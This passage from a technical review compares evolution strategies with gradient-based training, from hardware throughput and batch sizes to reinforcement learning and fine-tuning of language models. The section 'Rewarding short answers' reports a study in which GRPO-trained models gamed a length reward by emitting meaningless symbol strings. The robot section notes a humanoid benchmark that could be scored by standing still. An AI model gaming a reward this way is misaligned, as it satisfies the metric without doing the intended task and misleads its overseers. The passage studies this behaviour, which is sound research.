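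Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the throughput of plain inference and ran over a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy. They tested one linear layer of width 8,192 on one GPU and generated the random numbers in advance. Generating them during the test slows the method down, but storing them is practical because the numbers for 1,024 offspring take up only about 34 megabytes. EGGROLL also uses less memory because it has no backward pass. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights, one GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL and 64 with GRPO.

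These savings do not make the gradient estimate any better. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated its average squared error exactly for a small σ. For a layer with m outputs and n inputs, and N mirrored pairs, the error relative to the squared length of the gradient is

[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)] / N

The first two terms are the d + 1 of ordinary weight perturbation, and the rest is the extra error from using rank-one noise. At a width of 4,096, rank-one noise adds 0.098% to the error. In blocks of 16 by 16 weights from a language model, the formula predicts 25.7% more error than ordinary noise, and the measured increase was 26.4%. EGGROLL therefore removes nearly all of the hardware penalty, but the number of tests still grows with the number of weights.

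The restricted noise also biases the update. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which EGGROLL's average update pushes the weights away from the best point. The bias vanishes on any quadratic function and shrinks as σ falls. It seems small in practice. In the language model blocks, the average update had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the exact gradient.

### What more processors buy

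Extra processors shorten training by doing more of the work at once, but every method reaches a point where adding more no longer helps. On the round bowl with 10,000 weights, the formulas for weight perturbation give the following numbers for reducing the loss by a factor of 1,000.

| Directions tested per update | Updates | Forward passes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,000 | 138,000 |
| 100 | 690 | 139,000 |
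| 10,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 million |

Adding more directions starts to help less as their number approaches the number of weights, because little noise is left to remove. On a bowl with less uniform curvature, this happens near the effective dimension instead.

Gradient descent also reaches a point where extra processors help less, but that point depends on the data. Extra processors let each update average over more examples, which reduces the noise from the choice of examples. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that the best learning rate grows roughly in proportion to batch size when batches are small and levels off when they are large. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where larger batches stop helping once the remaining noise is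 small or the samples are too closely related.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the turning point for two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They continued training from various points with several batch sizes, for 2 billion tokens each, to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This critical batch size was similar for both models. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens per update. By enlarging the batch as training progressed, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

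A cluster of 4,096 GPUs could therefore process one document per GPU in each update without wasting much data. An evolution strategy on a billion-weight network could make good use of many more processors, but only because its estimates start out much noisier.

In the digit experiment of Zhang and colleagues, an evolution strategy would have needed 274,000 offspring per update to nearly match gradient descent over the same number of updates. With 274,000 processors testing one offspring each, an update would take at least as long as one forward pass. A gradient descent update takes about as long as three forward passes on a single processor. So even if communicating and combining the results took no time, the evolution strategy would finish at most about three times sooner, using 274,000 times as many processors.

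Kaya and Hashemi's fine-tuning experiments also suggest that less noisy estimates are not always the best use of extra computation. They replaced EGGROLL's mirrored pairs with single tests, subtracting the average score of the rest of the population from each offspring's score. The same number of tests then covers twice as many directions, which halved the squared error of the estimate. When they kept the number of tests and updates the same, the more accurate estimates made no clear difference in 13 of 14 settings. When they used the computation saved to make more updates in the same time, results improved significantly in 11 of 14. They kept the learning rate fixed, which probably explains the first result, since a less noisy estimate helps mainly by allowing larger steps.

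### Updating without waiting

Machines also lose time when some tests take longer than others, which is common when a language model works as an agent, taking many steps in an outside environment. In a synchronous method, workers that finish early wait for the slowest one. An asynchronous method updates the weights as soon as enough results have arrived, but some of those results come from tests of older weights.

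Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, tested how much it matters when results come from older weights. They trained a language model with 4 billion weights on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Each update used 16 offspring with 16 shopping tasks each, spread over four GPUs. When a result came from older weights, the program applied the old noise pattern to the current weights. They compared this with GRPO, with and without delays. The table shows the share of 128 held-out tasks that the trained model completed exactly.

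| Results used in each update | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All current | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Naturally asynchronous, at most one update old | 71.9% | 82.8% |
| All four updates old | 71.1% | 82.0% |
| All eight updates old | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Half current, the rest up to 128 updates old | 66.4% | |

The first two figures for the evolution strategy differ by a single task. The small size of the updates helps explain why delays did so little harm. The noise scale and step size imply that each update moved the weights only about an eighth as far as the noise moved each offspring. If successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions, an offspring from eight updates ago is about 6% farther from the current weights than a new one, and one from 128 updates ago is about 73% farther.

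The study has only one run per condition, and with 128 tasks, chance alone gives each figure an error of about 4 percentage points. GRPO also tolerated delays of up to four updates well, so this tolerance is not unique to evolution strategies. Hoy and colleagues estimate that the evolution strategy used 0.4 times as much computation as GRPO. A larger version that used 2.8 times as much reached 74.2%, still below GRPO's result without delays. The researchers simulated most of the delays and did not measure how much time asynchrony saves in practice.

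### Were chips and networks built for backpropagation?

Engineers developed today's chips and network designs largely for gradient descent, so the comparison may be unfair to other methods. Some of the best inference hardware is poorly suited to a backward pass. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues pointed out that evolution strategies could train directly on inference chips, which usually had too little memory for backpropagation. Evolution strategies also work with very low-precision arithmetic, which can distort computed gradients.

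Network designs may also be biased toward gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues argue that language models use transformers and similar designs partly because these have stable gradients. Older recurrent networks can keep track of a changing state more easily, but training them by gradient descent requires sending errors back through every time step. EGGROLL has no backward pass, so the researchers designed a recurrent network for it that uses only integers, mostly 8-bit ones, the fastest number format on the H100. The network has no activation functions and gets its nonlinearity from clipping numbers too large for 8 bits.

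Better chips could close only part of the gap between evolution strategies and gradient descent. EGGROLL already runs a large layer at up to 91% of the speed of plain inference, so a chip designed around it could improve that ratio by only about 10%. Skipping the backward pass cuts the computation per example to about a third, but in the digit experiment the simulated evolution strategy would have needed about 90,000 times as many forward passes as gradient descent on any chip. Hardware could make up the difference only if it ran forward passes tens of thousands of times more efficiently than a chip that can also run backward passes. Analog devices are the most plausible candidates, but so far engineers have trained only small networks on them.

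The argument about network design is harder to dismiss, because the digit network was a standard design for gradient descent, and a network designed for random search might have a much smaller effective dimension. Researchers have put far less work into such designs, so there is little evidence either way. The integer network is an early attempt. Its largest run reached a slightly lower loss than a transformer trained with backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

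## Tasks where the exact gradient is missing or misleading

On tasks such as recognising digits, backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the loss, which gives it an advantage over random search. In reinforcement learning, the reward also depends on an environment that backpropagation usually cannot pass through. Policy gradient methods therefore have to estimate the gradient by trial, as evolution strategies do, so their advantage over evolution strategies is smaller.

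### Noise in the actions or in the weights

Suppose a policy with one weight, w, steers a cart. At each step it pushes right with a probability that rises with w and equals 0.5 when w is 0. At that point, the logarithm of the probability changes with w at a rate of 0.5 for a push right and −0.5 for a push left. At the end of an episode, the program adds up the rates for all the pushes and multiplies the total by how far the reward exceeded the average. With six pushes right, four pushes left and a reward 3 points above average, the estimate is 3 × (6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5) = 3, so w goes up. The method needs the derivative of the policy but not of the cart's motion.

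Salimans and colleagues compared the noise in this estimate with the noise in an evolution strategy's estimate. They assumed that no single action has much effect on the total reward and that both methods explore equally. The variance of either estimate is then roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the factor that multiplies it. In a policy gradient, that factor is a sum with one random term for each step, so its variance grows in proportion to the length of the episode. In an evolution strategy, the factor is the weight's noise divided by σ, and the program draws the noise only once per episode. For the cart, with σ = 0.1, the variances are:

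| Steps in the episode | Policy gradient | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 |

The crossover point depends on σ, and the example has only one weight. With more weights, the evolution strategy draws more random numbers, while a policy gradient method still draws one for each action, so controlling four motors for 1,000 steps takes 4,000 however large the network is. Policy gradients thus resemble node perturbation applied only to the network's outputs, with backpropagation carrying the result back to the weights. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which exploring actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, compared with 17 for exploring the weights of a small policy.

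Policy gradient methods can reduce the noise in their gradient estimates by crediting each action with fewer rewards. One way is discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps later for 0.7%. Another way is to train a value function, a model that predicts future reward from the current situation, then count the real rewards for a few steps and use the prediction for the rest. Discounting biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects, and a value function biases it when its predictions are wrong. Salimans and colleagues concluded that evolution strategies are attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available.

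They tested part of this argument on the Atari game Pong by letting the policy choose a new action every one, two, three or four frames. Choosing more often gives each episode more steps, but the evolution strategy took around 100 updates to learn the game in all four cases.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues then trained networks on 51 Atari games and compared them with published results for A3C, a policy gradient method. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28, a mixed result like that of the later genetic algorithm. It used a billion frames per game, while A3C used 320 million. Salimans and colleagues estimated that matching A3C took 3 to 10 times as much data. The evolution strategy has no backward pass or value function, so each frame took about a third of the computation, and the total computation was about the same. With 720 processors,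 training took about an hour per game.

Some of this success depended on the network's design. In some games, randomly perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores contained no useful information. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with a form of normalisation that made the network more sensitive to small changes in the image.

On simulated robots, the evolution strategy matched the final performance of TRPO, a policy gradient method, using at most 10 times as much data. On the easier robots, it needed less data than TRPO.

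Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked how much of this required a neural network. They replaced the network with a linear policy, which sets each motor's output to a weighted sum of the sensor readings. For the two-legged walker, with 24 readings and 4 motors, that takes 96 weights. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the design Salimans and colleagues used for their robots, would need about 6,000.

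Their training method was also simple. It tested mirrored pairs of random changes to the weights, kept the directions in which at least one of the two tests scored well, and divided each step by the standard deviation of the rewards. It also rescaled the sensor readings so that each varied by a similar amount. The table shows how many million simulation steps each method needed to reach the same reward. Mania and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from Salimans and colleagues.

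| Robot | Random search, linear policy | Evolution strategy, neural network | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Walker2d | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

Random search also taught the simulated humanoid to walk. On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 runs with different random seeds reached a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes. The evolution strategy had taken 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, about 15 times as much computation.

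The results were less reliable than the averages suggest. Over 100 seeds, about 70% of runs succeeded on each robot except Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some of the slower humanoid runs produced policies that hopped on one leg or walked backwards. SAC, a policy gradient method that reuses old data, reached a reward of about 11,500 on HalfCheetah when given 10 million steps, compared with 5,024.

Mania and colleagues found a flaw in the benchmark. The humanoid earned 5 points for every step on which it had not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000. Earlier studies had counted the task as solved at a reward of 2,500 or 5,280. The humanoid could reach the lower threshold by standing still for just over half an episode.

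If 96 weights can be enough for these robots, success on them tells us little about whether random search can tune millions of weights. It does show that the policy gradient methods of the time used data poorly on fairly easy problems.

### Why policy gradients remained the norm

Despite these results, policy gradients stayed the usual choice. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) combines evolution with reinforcement learning. It uses PPO, a policy gradient method that succeeded TRPO, and describes PPO as the state of the art.

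One reason is data efficiency. An evolution strategy gets one number from an episode, while a policy gradient method can learn from the situation, action and reward at every step. PPO also goes over each batch a few times, while SAC and DQN store old experience and keep training on it, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The standard evolution strategy can only use tests of its current weights. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022) proposed treating a test of older weights as a larger, lopsided change to the current ones. This avoids wasting late results but biases the estimate towards the direction of recent updates.

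Value functions are another reason, because they let a method learn from part of an episode. Training them takes computation, which recent work has tried to reduce without giving up policy gradients. *GR2PO* (2026) describes such a method for robot control. The method completed a fixed amount of simulated practice sooner than SAC on three robots and sooner than PPO on two of them, although PPO improved faster at the start of some tasks.

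The third reason is that simulators became fast. In 2017, the main argument for evolution strategies was short training time on many processors, but policy gradient methods can now collect experience in thousands of simulations at once. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) ran PPO with 2,048 simulated environments in parallel. PPO often reached strong performance sooner than the more data-efficient methods SAC and TD-MPC2.

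Evolution still has a role in choosing the settings of these methods. *EvoRL* (2025) compared 128 PPO agents with fixed settings to populations of PPO agents whose settings evolved during training. The evolving populations did significantly better. Evolution searched over only a handful of settings, and gradients trained the weights.

### Exact gradients that explode

Some simulators are differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the exact gradient of the reward through the physics, but this gradient can still be useless. Each simulation step turns one state into the next, and the chain rule multiplies together the rates at which each state affects the one after it. If a small difference grows by 10% per step, it is about 36 quadrillion times larger after 400 steps. Systems in which small differences grow this way are chaotic. If the difference instead shrinks by 10% per step, almost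 nothing is left after 400 steps.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect with a smooth bowl covered in ripples. Suppose the loss is (x/10)² + 0.1 × sin(kx), where a larger k makes the ripples finer. At x = 5 the bowl slopes upward at 0.1, so a useful method should decrease x. Adding noise with σ = 0.3 to x blurs out the fine ripples. The blurred slope can be estimated by averaging the exact slopes at random points around x = 5, or by using only the losses at mirrored pairs of points, as an evolution strategy does. The table shows the standard deviation of a single estimate.

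| k | Exact slope at a random point | Estimate from a mirrored pair of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.25 |

The exact slope is far better when the ripples are gentle, but when they are fine, it is mostly the slope of the ripple the point lies on, and averaging away that noise at k = 100 would take thousands of samples. The ripples never change the loss by more than 0.1, so they distort an estimate based on losses much less.

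In a chaotic simulation, the loss surface develops finer ripples with every step. Metz and colleagues tried to teach Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk by sending gradients back through 400 steps of physics. No learning rate or other setting produced a useful policy, and clipping large gradients did not help. Cutting the backward pass into shorter stretches worked only for a narrow range of lengths, and very short stretches taught the robot to lunge forward and stop. PPO easily beat all of these, even though it ignores the simulator's derivatives.

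Random estimates of the gradient get noisier as the number of weights rises, so they are better only when the exact gradient is noisier still. In chaotic systems this can happen quickly, because the exact gradient's noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. However, not every physics simulation is chaotic. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a simulated chain thrown at a wall from almost identical starting points. When the chain bounced once and flew away, the spread of the gradients stopped growing. When a second wall made it bounce repeatedly, the spread kept growing, although the experiment was not designed to show that the growth is exponential.

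Ordinary neural networks also multiply many rates together, one for each layer, but they mostly avoid the problem because engineers can choose designs that keep the rates close to 1. In a physics simulation, the rates depend on the laws of physics, and changing those laws makes the simulation less accurate.

Recurrent networks are an intermediate case, because they apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, trained such networks by perturbing the weights with mirrored pairs of random signs. For a network with 10 million weights, this reduced memory use from 45 gigabytes to 4. To memorise a single batch, the method needed 19 times fewer updates than backpropagation. But each update used 512 pairs, or 1,024 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of about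 three for backpropagation, so the total computation was about 18 times higher.

### Long computations in short pieces

Evolution strategies avoid exploding gradients, but they normally have to run the whole computation before each update. This is slow when the computation is itself a long training run, for example when choosing a learning rate by how well a network trains with it. Scoring only short pieces of the run is faster but biased, because the learning rate that lowers the loss most over 10 steps may be a poor one over 5,000.

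*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to use short pieces without this bias.

1. Start several copies of the computation, each with its own state.
2. For the next short piece, add new random noise to each copy's parameters and continue from where that copy stopped.
3. Multiply each copy's loss on the piece by the sum of all the noise that copy has received since the start.
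4. Average the results over the copies, update the parameters and go back to step 2.

The sum in step 3 removes the bias. If a copy received noise of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 in its first three pieces, its loss on the third piece depends on all three. An ordinary evolution strategy applied to short pieces would multiply that loss by 0.3, while the persistent version multiplies it by the sum of all three, 0.2. But the sum gets larger over time, which makes the estimate noisier. In a test on a small recurrent network, the estimate's noise first fell as the researchers cut the sequence into more pieces, then rose in proportion to the number of pieces. Each copy's state also depends partly on older parameters, which adds a small error unless the learning rate is low.

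Vicol and colleagues tested the method on Swimmer with a linear policy. The method matched an evolution strategy that used whole episodes and needed slightly less simulation, while an ordinary evolution strategy on partial episodes failed. It also tuned 29 settings of a small image classifier at once, including the sizes of its layers, and beat random search with less computation. It can optimize a classifier's accuracy directly, which gradient descent cannot do because accuracy changes in jumps.

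### Training an optimiser

The largest application of evolution strategies to a long computation is probably VeLO, a learned optimiser (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). VeLO is a small neural network that does the job of a rule such as gradient descent. It takes another network's gradients, which still come from backpropagation, and outputs changes to that network's weights. The researchers used an evolution strategy only to train VeLO itself. Each test used a slightly different version of the optimiser to train a whole network, and the score was the final loss. A tiny change to the optimiser can change the course of a training run, so the researchers needed the evolution strategy's smoothing of the loss to keep VeLO's own training stable.

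VeLO's developers chose full training runs over short pieces to target the loss at the end of training. This was much less efficient. Training VeLO took about 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, using 1,000 to 4,000 chips over four weeks.

On 83 small test tasks, VeLO beat every hand-designed optimiser whose learning rate the researchers had tuned. On about half of the tasks, it was more than four times as fast as Adam, the most common of these. It did badly on networks with more than about 500 million weights, which were far larger than those it was trained on, and on runs longer than 200,000 steps, the longest in its training.

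The computation would be justified only if VeLO worked well on new tasks. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested this on four larger tasks. VeLO was not consistently better or faster than hand-designed optimisers, even though those ran with default settings. It was also sensitive to the planned length of training, the one number a user has to supply. On one task, VeLO reached the target loss in time only if the user understated this length by a quarter, and on another only if the user gave the full length.

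Later work has greatly reduced the compute needed to train learned optimisers. *Celo2* (2026) uses persistent evolution strategies, which update the optimiser after each short segment of training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained theirs in under 7 hours on one H100 GPU, partly by having them learn from expert optimisers. They note that learned optimisers still often cannot compete with hand-designed ones.

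### Simulators inside the loop

Evolution strategies can also improve a policy that gradient descent has already trained. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, used an evolution strategy to reduce the friction of a turbulent flow along a wall. Their controller blows or sucks fluid through small patches of the wall in response to the flow above them. Every patch uses the same network, which has 48,833 weights.

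They first trained the network with a gradient-based reinforcement learning method on a small simulated channel with 256 patches, then moved it to a channel 16 times larger, with 4,096 patches, where it reduced drag by 19.0%. Continuing with the same method would have been difficult because it relies on a value function to work out how much each patch contributed, which gets harder as the number of patches grows. The total flow through the wall also has to be zero at every moment, so each patch's action depends on all the others.

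The evolution strategy avoided the problem by scoring the whole wall at once. Eight updates, each testing 12 mirrored pairs, took 192 simulations and 19 hours on one GPU. Drag reduction rose to 25.7%, compared with 22.5% for opposition control, a standard method that pushes against the flow near the wall. The simulations within an update are independent, so 24 GPUs could have finished in about 50 minutes.

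With 12 pairs and 48,833 weights, the formula √(n/(n + d)) gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, so it is surprising that eight updates were enough. Gradient descent had probably already brought the weights to a region where many small changes help. The researchers did not try the evolution strategy from random weights, and the result comes from a single run. The improvement did hold when they tested the final controller over a period about 17 times longer than the one used for scoring. The choice of score also mattered a great deal. When they rewarded energy savings without penalising abrupt or very strong actions, the search produced a large travelling wave that suited the size of the simulated channel and did not control the turbulence.

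For much larger networks, it can be better to perturb the actions than the weights. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, trained robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They judged that perturbing so many weights would be extremely inefficient, and that even small changes might cause unsafe movements. They added noise to the planned movements, ran them and recorded which succeeded. They then used backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the model's movements became more like the successful ones and less like the failures. Their method did about as well as reinforcement learning, without a value function.

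## Fine-tuning large language models with evolution strategies

An evolution strategy needs only a score for each answer, so it suits fine-tuning a language model on tasks where a program can check the answer. But language models have so many weights that the update is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With n = 30 perturbations of d = 3 billion weights, the formula √(n/(n + d)) gives a cosine similarity of 0.0001 between the two. Since 2025, several groups have nevertheless matched or beaten GRPO, a gradient-based method, with evolution strategies. Researchers disagree about how much computation the method takes, whether it damages a model's other skills, and why it works.

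### One mirrored pair to save memory

Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO in 2023 to fine-tune language models with less memory. It uses Spall's two-point method, testing only one mirrored pair of perturbations per step. Because it has no backward pass, it needs little more memory than running the model. The gradient estimate is very poor, though. For a billion weights, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.000025. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026), MeZO greatly reduced memory use but performed no better than other methods.

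Mirrored pairs work well on a smooth loss, but less well when the reward depends on a whole written answer. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* compared the two cases on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On SST-2, a sentiment classification test, the two losses in a pair had a correlation of 0.92, and subtracting one from the other cut the variance to 16% of that of a single loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model writes out a solution and earns a reward if the answer is right, the correlation was only 0.13, and subtracting doubled the variance. A tiny change to the weights can alter an early word, which changes the rest of the solution. In a full training run on GSM8K, mirrored pairs gave no advantage over single tests.

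### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues perturbed every weight of the model. They followed the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, but with a population of only 30 perturbed copies and without mirrored pairs. The noise scale σ was 0.001, and each update moved the weights by 0.0005 times the score-weighted average of the noise patterns. Instead of ranks, they used standardised scores, subtracting the mean of the 30 copies' average rewards from each copy's average and dividing by the standard deviation of those averages. Each copy always generated its most likely next token, so the copies differed only because of their weights. The program rebuilt the noise from seeds, so it never had to store 30 models.

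The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 puzzles for 500 updates and tested on 2,000 others. Each run used 3 million answers, and the researchers stopped the reinforcement learning baselines (versions of PPO and GRPO) after the same number. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

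| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning baseline | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy beat the reinforcement learning baselines on all seven models using the same settings throughout. However, the baselines may have been weak. Qiu and colleagues write that they searched for good settings in each reinforcement learning experiment, but the search they document covers only the older implementations. On six of the seven models, the strongest baseline was a newer implementation that ran with its software library's default settings.

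*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models, again with 200 training examples and equal numbers of answers, and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, it solved 37.6% of puzzles against 15.2% for the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues' best baseline had reached only 14.9% on the same model. Abdi and colleagues reported the best score during training, which raises their figures somewhat but can hardly explain a gap this large. In most of these comparisons, how well GRPO is set up evidently matters more than which method is used.

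### Rewarding short answers

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. To study it, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer concisely. The training set had two questions, one of which was 3 + 5. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of that length received a perfect score. They then tested the model on eight other questions, such as the capital of France.

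GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, which a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour prevented. The evolution strategy never did this, even without such a penalty. At a reward of 0.889 out of 1, its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much the output probabilities have changed, was 0.27. GRPO runs that reached a similar reward without producing nonsense had values of about 1.4 to 1.6. The evolution strategy's reward also varied about 5 to 15 times less between repeated runs than GRPO's.

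Qiu and colleagues attribute this to what each method rewards. GRPO adds randomness at every token, so it may find one odd token that scores well and reinforce it. An evolution strategy raises the average score of many slightly perturbed copies of a model, and a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to that average. The explanation fits the robustness that Lehman and colleagues found in simulated walkers, but two training questions and one model are weak evidence for a general claim. On this scale, a reward of 0.889 leaves the average answer about 220 characters away from the ideal length, so the task was far from solved.

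### Mathematics

In a harder test, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition-style problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared it with published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They had no separate validation set, so they chose checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, which favours the evolution strategy. The table shows the checkpoint they chose using MATH500 alone, so its scores on the other four benchmarks are fairer. Oat-Zero was trained with a variant of GRPO.

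| Benchmark (% correct) | Original model | Oat-Zero | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.5 | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Minerva | 8.8 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 62.7 | 54.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

The evolution strategy performed about as well as the other method on three benchmarks and worse on two. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the gap was four problems. Either method produced most of the improvement over the original model.

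### Counting the computation

GRPO uses more computation than an evolution strategy for the same number of answers. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) measures computation in units of one forward pass. An evolution strategy takes one unit per answer, while GRPO takes four because it needs a forward pass, a backward pass that counts as two units, and another forward pass through the original model for comparison. By this count, the baselines of Qiu and colleagues used about four times as much computation as the evolution strategy that outperformed them.

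The comparison reverses if GRPO stops once it has learned enough. Hoy and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, with 200 training examples each. GRPO used about 40,000 answers per task. The evolution strategy used 600,000 answers in 100 updates and 1.8 million in 300.

| Task (% correct) | Original model | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 updates | Evolution strategy, 300 updates |
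|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Computation, relative to GRPO | | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

With 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, the evolution strategy was ahead on three tasks and well behind on chemistry. With 11.2 times as much, it led on all four. The computation count includes the comparison pass, which GRPO needed only for monitoring in this study, and omits the pass that generates each answer. These passes take about the same amount of computation, so the total is roughly right.

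The ratio depends heavily on the settings. In the online shopping experiment with delayed updates, the evolution strategy used 0.4 times as much computation as GRPO and scored slightly lower. The number of answers also matters, separately from computation, when each one takes a lot of work to judge. A program can check 1.8 million arithmetic puzzles with very little computation, but human raters could not feasibly check that many.

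Evolution strategies do better when methods are compared by elapsed time on fixed hardware, because a GPU that stores no activations can generate more answers at once. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent model with 1.5 billion weights using EGGROLL and GRPO, giving each the same hardware and time. EGGROLL solved 35% of the Countdown validation puzzles and GRPO 23%, and EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K. It generated many more answers, which more than made up for its less informative updates. The hardware was short of memory, and on a cluster with plenty of it, GRPO would lose less by having to store activations.

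### Forgetting other skills

Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 200 Countdown puzzles and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short text. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

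The evolution strategy also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did, and it changed nearly all of them, whereas GRPO left about 95% almost unchanged. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

Hoy and colleagues traced the changes to random drift in directions that do not affect the reward. The scores carry no information about these directions, so each update adds a random step along them. With learning rate α, T updates and a population of N, a typical weight ends up about α√(T/N) from its starting value. For their model, the formula predicts a total distance of about 87 after 100 updates. They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

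They also trained the model on the four tasks one after another, for 100 updates each, and tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

| Updates so far | Typical drift of one weight | MMLU, evolution strategy | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 200 | 0.0019 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| 300 | 0.0024 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| 400 | 0.0027 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

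Over the first 100 updates, the evolution strategy did no more harm than GRPO, but the harm grew as the drift accumulated. However, on IFEval, a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points over the whole sequence, while GRPO lost 1.3. The model trained with the evolution strategy also forgot some of the tasks it had just learned. Its Countdown accuracy, averaged over three runs, fell from 74.5% after the first task to 64.9% after the fourth, though the runs varied widely. GRPO's rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. With 300 updates per task, the evolution strategy degraded much more.

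In August 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reported little forgetting. It trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five unrelated question sets. After training with the evolution strategy, the models' average accuracy on single answers to those questions changed by −0.5 to +1.5 points. The study attributes the earlier result from Abdi and colleagues to overfitting, because they used only 200 training examples, one model and one test of other skills.

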